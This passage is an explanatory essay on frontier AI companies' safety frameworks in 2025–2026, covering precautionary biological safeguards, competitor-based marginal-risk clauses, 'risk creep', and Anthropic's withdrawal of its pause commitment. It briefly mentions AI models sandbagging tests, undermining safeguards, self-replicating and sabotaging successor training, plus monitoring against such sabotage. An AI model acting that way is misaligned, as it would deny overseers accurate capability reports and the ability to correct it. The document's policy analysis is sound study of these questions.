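OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the first time it had done so for a release. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, its definition of "High". It turned on the safeguards for that level as a precaution, which included training the model to refuse requests with both peaceful and dangerous uses, monitoring conversations as they happened, and acting against the accounts of suspected abusers.

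Three months earlier, OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini after reporting only four biological evaluations, compared with ten for Opus 4. Epoch AI considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4 but could not say how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, because nobody had published a comparison. Two companies with similar models could therefore reach different decisions only because one had tested its model more thoroughly.

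Google DeepMind deals with the uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches the alert threshold may not have reached the critical level, but it could do so before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind had not determined whether it had also reached the critical level, and added safeguards as a precaution.

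An alert threshold lets a company decide in advance how close a model can get to a dangerous capability before the company responds. Anthropic had to make that decision after seeing a figure of 2.53. But the threshold's reliability depends on the tests used to check it. Epoch AI counted about 80% of DeepMind's biological evaluations for Gemini 2.5 Pro as automatically graded benchmarks, compared with about 40% of Anthropic's for Opus 4. Four of the eight developers in the review (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing showing whether they ran biological evaluations.

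### When precaution is worth the cost

The argument for acting before the evidence is in can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that a model really has the dangerous ability, H the harm to expect if it does and the company releases it without extra safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent most of the harm, the company should apply them when

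p × H > C.

Safeguards can be worth their cost even when p is well below 1. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, and an unprotected model with the ability would raise the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. H is then $200 million a year. If the safeguards cost $20 million a year and would prevent all of that harm, they are worth having once p passes 10%. If they would prevent only half of it, the threshold rises to 20%.

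These numbers are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the model would add only one in 10,000 to the yearly chance, H falls to $20 million and the safeguards barely pay for themselves even when the danger is certain. Anthropic wrote that nobody could put a well-grounded figure on this risk, which is why it interpreted its standard in words. The inequality shows what a company has to believe to justify the safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether the company should use them.

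Two further considerations favour precaution. A company can turn safeguards off if they prove unnecessary, but it can't take back advice that someone has already used. The company also learns from running the safeguards, as Anthropic hoped to.

In 2026 Anthropic said it had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but that being unable to rule out danger had turned out to be a weak argument. This matters because Anthropic's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can switch to an equally capable rival model that has none.

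Events in 2025 only partly support this objection. OpenAI and DeepMind took similar steps within three months, and Anthropic noted that some other companies had adopted classifiers like its own. They may have been responding to their own results rather than Anthropic's, but they acted without a definite finding. Governments were harder to persuade, and Anthropic complained that safety had made little progress with the American federal government. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a precautionary finding will start a collective response, but a much weaker reason for a company not to protect its own model.

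The other objection is that C, the cost of precaution, rises with each threshold. Anthropic could afford ASL-3 on its own, at what it called reasonable cost. Higher levels may require protection against the most capable states. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the strictest standard for protecting weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. If the required safeguards don't exist, the only precaution left is to hold back the model or stop training, which costs a company far more than running classifiers.

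But H also rises, because a model that could help a state build new weapons is more dangerous than one that helps an amateur with known ones. A higher cost therefore does not by itself make precaution a bad choice. It does make precaution much harder for one company to carry out alone, and it gives that company a stronger motive to conclude that it has ruled the danger out. Anthropic used both the ambiguity and the rising cost to justify rewriting its policy in February 2026. OpenAI faced the more expensive kind of decision later that year, when it could not rule out its "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

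### A better trial, nine months later

A good measurement of p could remove much of this uncertainty for a company. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 comes closest, because it included the physical work that Anthropic's planning trial left out.

Of the participants with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. In groups of about 76 people, that is four people against five, so a different result for one person could have evened the counts. A later analysis that pooled the individual tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have had any effect from making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely.

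The trial is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, or more than four times as many participants as this trial had.

The 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable was a ratio for scores on a written plan, while the interval is for success at laboratory tasks. Nobody has shown that a given ratio means the same amount of danger in both, so the interval's upper end of 2.62 does not establish that the risk was acceptable.

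By the time the results came out, developers had also released newer models than those of summer 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That same month, Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but called the results ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. If Opus 4.6 had been tested on the same timetable as in Hong and colleagues' trial, the results would not have been available until autumn 2026.

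## 2025: clauses that tie safeguards to what competitors do

The three companies that switched on safeguards as a precaution in 2025 also had provisions in their frameworks that could let them use weaker safeguards if a rival had a similar model with less protection. OpenAI wrote the most detailed provision in April 2025, as part of a new framework that also changed which dangers the company would test for and what it had to do before releasing a dangerous model.

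### OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's 2023 beta scored models at four levels in four areas. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in three areas it calls "tracked categories". A capability qualifies only if OpenAI can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.

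| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
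| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI put five other dangers into "research categories", which it studies but does not yet measure against High and Critical levels. Four concern what a model might do: act alone over long periods, deliberately do badly on tests, replicate itself, or undermine safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI thought that it did not yet understand the threat from self-replication well enough to track it, and that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

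Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, the model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The safeguards report lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, how well it works, and the risk that remains. An internal advisory group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation.

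OpenAI's 2023 framework limited release based on a model's risk score after safeguards, while "High" in the new framework describes what a model can do before safeguards. A dangerous model with good safeguards could therefore be released under either version. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, made the change sound larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models.

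OpenAI mainly changed how it judged the safeguards. It had planned to rerun the capability tests with the safeguards on, but it now called that method flawed and said it would assess each safeguard directly. This is probably a better test, because a model that refuses a dangerous question during an evaluation may still answer it after a jailbreak. But OpenAI also replaced a fixed maximum score with the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which sets no numerical limit.

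OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four areas in the beta. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It would rely on its rules for users, such as limits on political campaigning, and on investigating misuse after release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher told them the decision was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

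OpenAI cited no evaluation result as its reason for dropping persuasion, so the change was a decision about scope rather than a response to a test. By contrast, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the first version lacked, though Google describes this threshold as exploratory.

### The conditions on OpenAI's competitor clause

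A competitor clause depends on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to some baseline. OpenAI's clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on these conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
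- It must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release such a system. The framework itself also covers rivals that have developed one but not released it. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a claim about an unreleased model.

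The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards but not to drop them. OpenAI did not say whether it could also relax the rule that halts development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Goldman and Kahn described the clause more broadly, writing that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions and that a race to the bottom would follow.

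Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. None of the four conditions applies to this judgment. The group could find modest safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's are worse, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment because it would not formally have lowered any requirement. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so the comparison might still appear there.

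### What other developers wrote

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organizations with safety frameworks and found that at least six referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. They name Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not xAI, which is also among the thirteen.

Under Google's version 3.0, the company may consider competitors' models when it decides whether it has reduced the risk of misuse enough to release its own. It can take into account that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. Google can also accept a lower level of security for a model's weights than it recommends if other companies apply that level to similar models. OpenAI, by contrast, has to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's if it adjusts its requirements in response to that rival,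 and it has to announce the adjustment. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google's score for defining acceptable risk because of Google's provision on competitors.

Google limits the comparison. For models that could speed up AI research, it does not list rivals' safeguards among its considerations for release, but it still allows the comparison for security. In version 3.0 it also removed a sentence that, as Williams and colleagues note, meant its adoption of the whole framework might depend on what others did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the comparison and extends it to a new set of lower thresholds.

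Meta's February 2025 framework builds a comparison with other models into its risk threshold. A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If a rival's model already makes the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model may never reach the level at which the company would have to stop development. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies this in practice. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with already available tools, and Microsoft explicitly includes other developers' open-weight models.

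OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its biological threshold, Anthropic used those available in 2023, and Google uses a world without generative AI. The companies consider competitors only later, when they decide how strong their safeguards must be. A company can therefore report that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold and still justify weaker safeguards by citing what a competitor does.

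If Anthropic lowered its safeguards under the footnote it added in October 2024, it would have to stay more conservative than the rival and press for government regulation. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic replaced the footnote with an appendix in which a rival's conduct mostly raises the standard. The appendix covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clearly no rival will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary for as long as it has a significant lead |
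| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those rivals' overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A rival uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model here is one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, a test Anthropic had used since RSP 2.0. The appendix doesn't cover the likely case where several companies are closely matched and one is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and its commitment to match its rivals doesn't take effect because the careless company keeps it from having the strong evidence it needs about all of them.

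In that situation, Anthropic can argue that its models add little to the risk that others already create. If it relies partly on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

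It is unclear whether any developer has used one of these provisions to lower its safeguards. OpenAI has promised to say publicly if it uses its clause, so formal use should be visible, but a company could consider a rival's model in an internal review without outsiders noticing. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue without strong ones, had not yet arisen.

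### The case for looking at rivals

If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, an attacker blocked by one company's classifiers can use that model instead. The classifiers then prevent little harm, but they still cost money and refuse some legitimate users.

In the invented example from the discussion of precaution, safeguards costing $20 million a year were worth having once the chance of danger passed 10%. If nine in ten attackers would switch to the rival, the same safeguards would prevent only a tenth as much harm, and would barely pay for themselves even if the company were certain of the danger.

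The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) makes the industry's case for flexibility. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were the six companies that Williams and colleagues identified. The paper argues that a standard fixed in 2023, for example, could put a careful developer at a disadvantage and prove impossible to sustain while others do less. It adds that a fixed standard would ignore changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

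The argument is strongest when the rival's model has open weights, because nobody can recall such a model and other developers can download and test it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that an open model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But it finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

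When a rival's model is closed, a company may be unable to find out what it needs to know about the rival. It first has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, and Anthropic could not determine how dangerous even its own Claude Opus 4 was. Williams and colleagues point out that companies sometimes evaluate each other's models, which would help.

The company then has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some of their safeguards secret, and different methods can give similar protection. A company that underestimates a rival's safeguards may lower its own without good reason. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) raised two related worries about an early version of such clauses, which let a company set its rules aside to compete with reckless rivals. One company could act in a way it considers responsible and still lead another to invoke its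 clause. A dishonest company could also accuse its rivals of recklessness to move as fast as it had already wanted to.

Even if the company is right about its rival, a second unprotected model may add to the danger. Williams and colleagues argue that some risks grow with the number of users. Their examples, such as harmful health advice, mostly fall outside the catastrophes these frameworks cover, but the argument also applies to some deliberate misuse. A determined attacker will look for the least protected model, but others may try only the product they already use. Attackers could also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

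Williams and colleagues add that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is a little unfair, since passengers on one airline gain nothing from another airline's safety measures, whereas an attacker can choose between AI models. But it shows how unusual it is for a company to set its own product's safety standards by a competitor's failings.

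### How each release becomes the next baseline

The marginal-risk argument can be sound for every release and still lead to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. Each company's release becomes part of the baseline for its rivals, so each increase can look small even as the total risk grows.

Take two companies that begin by accepting a 1% chance of catastrophe. They take turns releasing models, and each release accepts a tenth more risk than the last. After n releases the accepted risk is

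1% × 1.1ⁿ.

The accepted risk is 1.1% after the first release, about 1.6% after the fifth, and about 2.6% after the tenth, when each company has made five releases. The largest increase, from the ninth release to the tenth, is less than a quarter of a percentage point. If both companies had instead agreed never to go more than a tenth above the original 1%, the accepted risk would have stopped at 1.1%.

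The accepted risk grows with the number of companies. If five companies each made five releases on the same terms, it would reach about 10.8%. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about the number of companies and adds that a company can get around a limit on any single increase by taking smaller steps more often.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers express an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, fixed steps of 0.1 percentage points would only slow the growth, leading to 2% after ten releases instead of 2.6%. The paper also warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

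None of the clauses openly permits the extra tenth. OpenAI rules out any adjustment that "meaningfully" increases overall risk, and it has to remain more protective than its rival. The outcome therefore depends on who decides whether an increase is meaningful, and how. OpenAI gives no figure, and its leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic at least requires its board and the Trust to approve a risk report that relies heavily on this kind of reasoning.

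Current tests also could not detect a change as small as a tenth, since even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to detect a doubling reliably. A company could therefore conclude in good faith that there had been no meaningful increase, and it might reach the same conclusion ten times in a row.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this problem "risk creep" and warns that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, as it does in the example.

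Standards could also fall at many companies at once. If one company releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, every company with a competitor clause could cite that release. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would then require very little, because that developer would have almost no safeguards to exceed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. The participants were not running companies, which have boards and reputations to consider, so the experiment cannot show how often a developer would make the same choice. But it suggests that a clause that lets a developer weaken its safeguards in response to a rival will be most tempting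 to developers who are behind.

Researchers and developers have proposed several remedies. The Forum suggests that companies promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough about their safeguards for others to check them. This would stop a company from falling below its rivals, but would not reverse a decline in the standard that had already happened. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly meets this recommendation by committing the company to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

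## November 2025 to June 2026: Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the months before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to tell whether its newest models had crossed a threshold for AI research. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model reached this threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. But in the system cards for that model and for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it warned that the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. On its policy page, Anthropic added that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

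A benchmark can show that a model completes a given set of research tasks, but a junior researcher also has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong, or decide which of two dull-looking results to follow up. Once a model does well on the tasks that software can score, someone has to judge how much of the job it still can't do.

Anthropic still had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. For AI R&D-4, that would only have meant writing the "affirmative case" about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, because Anthropic already had the required ASL-3 security.

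Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but did much of the extra work anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report assesses the risk that a model might undermine the company's work from inside, for instance by interfering with the training of its successors. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 because, it said, it did not want to rely solely on the subjective assessments.

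That was a reasonable way to handle a doubtful result. It resembled the precautionary activation of May 2025, except that this time Anthropic maintained that it had ruled the threshold out. The answer mattered little while the consequences of reaching the threshold were so light. But the next threshold, AI R&D-5, required at least ASL-4 security, and if Anthropic could rule out the lower threshold only by judgement, it could expect the same difficulty with the higher one. Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic replaced the two thresholds with a single one that used its existing test for AI R&D-5.

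### The old promise and the new division

In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The company would have to wait if the safeguards were not ready. The 2023 version had promised a pause outright, though since October 2024 a footnote had allowed an exception if rivals were less careful.

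Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains no such commitment. It divides Anthropic's old requirements into measures the company plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and measures it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Threshold in version 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
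|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significantly helps better-supported teams make new weapons, far worse than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, study the likeliest threats and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
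| Has enough access and autonomy inside an important organization that serious sabotage is plausible | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Could compress two years of AI progress into one | Pursue a list of research, monitoring and testing goals, and publish the findings | A strong argument covering top-tier states, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

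RAND's Security Level 4 is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. The old policy required Anthropic itself to reach roughly that level once a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, but Security Level 4 now appears only in the right-hand column.

The recommendations in that column are demanding. In the last row, for example, Anthropic recommends internal controls strong enough that even a company's chief executive could not bypass its rules on using the models. Anthropic therefore kept a high standard for what safety would require, but withdrew its promise to meet that standard whether or not other developers do. It expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage, but does not guarantee it.

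GovAI describes this as a change of default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead (see the appendix on competitors). Its existing safeguards did not get weaker. But GovAI also points out that it is unclear from the new text whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even its own plan.

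Anthropic also changed its list of dangers, adding sabotage and dropping radiological and nuclear weapons. It dropped cyber operations too, which it had said it was assessing but had never made a formal category. Anthropic did not explain these removals in the policy. GovAI guesses that the company had come to think such risks were unlikely to reach catastrophic scale.

### Roadmaps and risk reports

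Anthropic introduced two kinds of document to partly replace its promise to pause. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals in security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. One goal was to start "moonshot" projects to protect the company's systems from the best-resourced attackers. Another was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks better than the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined. A third was to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

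Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and promises to grade its own progress in public. It may change the goals. It is rightly worried about making a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach it, but it promises only to "strive to avoid" doing so.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. He expected achievable goals to motivate staff better than goals far out of reach. In his experience, the old policy had influence mainly because everyone at the company knew that leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. This had happened with the work on jailbreaks for ASL-3. He also admitted that nobody yet knew whether the roadmap would have as much influence without the threat of a delay.

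The other new document, the risk report, appears every three to six months and covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models together. Under version 3.0, it also had to cover models used only inside the company if they posed significant additional risks or did large-scale research without human involvement. For each threat, Anthropic describes what its models can do, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also list any times since the previous report that it departed from the safeguards it had described, and any roadmap goals it missed.

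If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. It also has to publish one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significant new risks.

GovAI knows of no other frontier company that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. It thinks the coverage of internal models is especially useful because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. Its main reservation is that Anthropic sets the goals, judges the progress and chooses what to redact. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

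In an affirmative case, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In the risk report that replaced it, Anthropic could conclude that the risk was high and still release the model, provided it gave its reasons. Karnofsky saw an advantage in this, because staff can describe a danger more honestly when doing so doesn't oblige the company to stop. The disadvantage is that even an honest description doesn't protect anyone unless someone acts on it.

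### Would ambiguous thresholds justify the change?

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. It pointed to biology, where it had applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them, and where later results had not settled the question.

Unclear results are, on their own, a weak reason to drop a promise to pause. Under the old rule, an unclear result counted against the company, so it should have led to more safeguards. That happened in May 2025, at what Anthropic called reasonable cost.

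Karnofsky gave a better version of the argument. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wanted it gone. GovAI mentions the same perverse incentive. When a test is vague and carries a ruinous penalty, companies are likely to reach convenient conclusions, and removing the penalty should make them more honest.

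Another possible remedy was to let someone else judge the test. Anthropic accepted this in principle, writing in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It thought no well-established organization was ready to do even the more modest job of reviewing its risk reports. That is a fair practical objection, but it is at least as good a reason to build such organizations as to remove the penalty.

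### Slow governments

Anthropic complained that it had expected governments to help by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, but that policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and economic growth. The company saw some success in the safety frameworks that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require, but these fell short of the coordination it had hoped for.

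Karnofsky put less weight on the poor prospects for strong regulation than Anthropic did in its official announcement. He already knew those prospects were poor, and he presented the revision as mainly a correction of design flaws. It is therefore a little unclear how far the political situation caused the change rather than just making it easier to defend.

GovAI argues that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing for regulation harder than it appears to be. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter on Karnofsky's explanation, went further and objected to treating political will as something that simply happens to AI companies. McInnis argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could help create that will by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

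Slow government action explains why the promise had become harder to keep, but Anthropic had not told the public in 2023 that it would pause only if governments acted.

### Safeguards that one company cannot achieve alone

The reason most relevant to the pause was the difficulty of the higher safeguards. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, but its rough outlines called for protecting models from the most capable states. It could have defined the levels to make compliance easy, but said it had rejected that option because it would defeat the policy's purpose.

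Anthropic cited RAND's finding that Security Level 5 is not currently possible. But the security Anthropic now recommends for its higher thresholds is roughly Level 4, which according to GovAI is what the old policy called the ASL-4 security standard. RAND's finding therefore doesn't show that Anthropic could not have met its next standard alone.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. So the safeguards might have been achievable if Anthropic had accepted falling behind. The promise to pause had covered exactly this situation, so the dispute is about whether a pause by one company would do any good.

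Anthropic thinks pausing alone could do harm. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company felt that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Karnofsky added that a pause in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thought that the developer leading a race is the most credible one to propose ending it.

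GovAI agrees that the collective problem is real, but thinks this argument overlooks how a pause could influence others. If a company gives up revenue because it thinks its model is dangerous, others are likely to believe the warning, and that might provoke the collective action Anthropic wants. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would not have the same effect. Chris Painter of METR also worried that without thresholds at which a company must stop, danger could rise gradually without ever causing alarm.

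Neither side had much evidence because, by Anthropic's account, the situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky did not rule out a future unilateral pause, but he doubted that anyone could specify in advance when one would be wise.

### The argument over a broken promise

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. He objected that Anthropic had presented the promise as unconditional, benefited from people's belief in it, and then said it had been conditional all along.

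He had some evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him as recalling more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their systems against state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz also reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the 2023 policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

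If Anthropic had meant that it would hold back only as long as others did, Habryka argued, it could have written that.

Karnofsky replied that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He had helped to develop the original idea in 2023, before he worked there, and the early proposals had included escape clauses. He had hoped mainly for regulation, and for pressure inside companies to take safeguards seriously, rather than for a voluntary pause. He regretted that the first policy gave the impression of a stronger commitment, but thought people should judge a revision on its merits and not assume that any loosening is dishonourable.

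Hubinger offered a narrower defence, saying that he had described where the lines were and had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. His colleague Drake Thomas thought version 3.0 was an improvement, but wrote that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement, his own included, and said it deserved criticism.

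The record supports Karnofsky on what the text allowed and Habryka on what Anthropic let people believe. The old footnote made an exception only when a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can go ahead even if it is the first to cross a threshold, unless it is clearly in the lead or all its close rivals can show that they have contained the risk. This permission is much broader, and Anthropic did not disclose it merely by reserving a general right to amend the policy.

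Mowshowitz was more concerned about what would happen to later promises. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, which he thought far better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. But he concluded that outsiders should now read the company's plans as statements of intent, and that Anthropic should stop calling them commitments. He had some trust in the people who ran the company and expected it to behave better than its policy required, but he no longer thought the policy's text added much to that trust.

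He also feared that the decision would make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety. GovAI shares this fear, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Karnofsky thought there was little to lose, because he did not believe such a policy would lead any frontier company to make a long unilateral pause.

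GovAI's view of the rewrite was rather negative at first but later improved. It thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and eventually invoke the footnote, or drop it and explain why. It preferred the last option, partly because it had already thought a pause unlikely.

The timing gives some support to both readings. Anthropic made the change before it had declared any model to be over one of the higher thresholds, so it was not openly changing the policy to release a blocked model. But Karnofsky, the adviser whose main job was the policy, had been arguing since February 2025 for removing the commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards. Anthropic still described the policy as that commitment when it published version 2.2 in May 2025, and people outside the company did not learn of his efforts until February 2026.

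### The April amendments and Claude Mythos Preview

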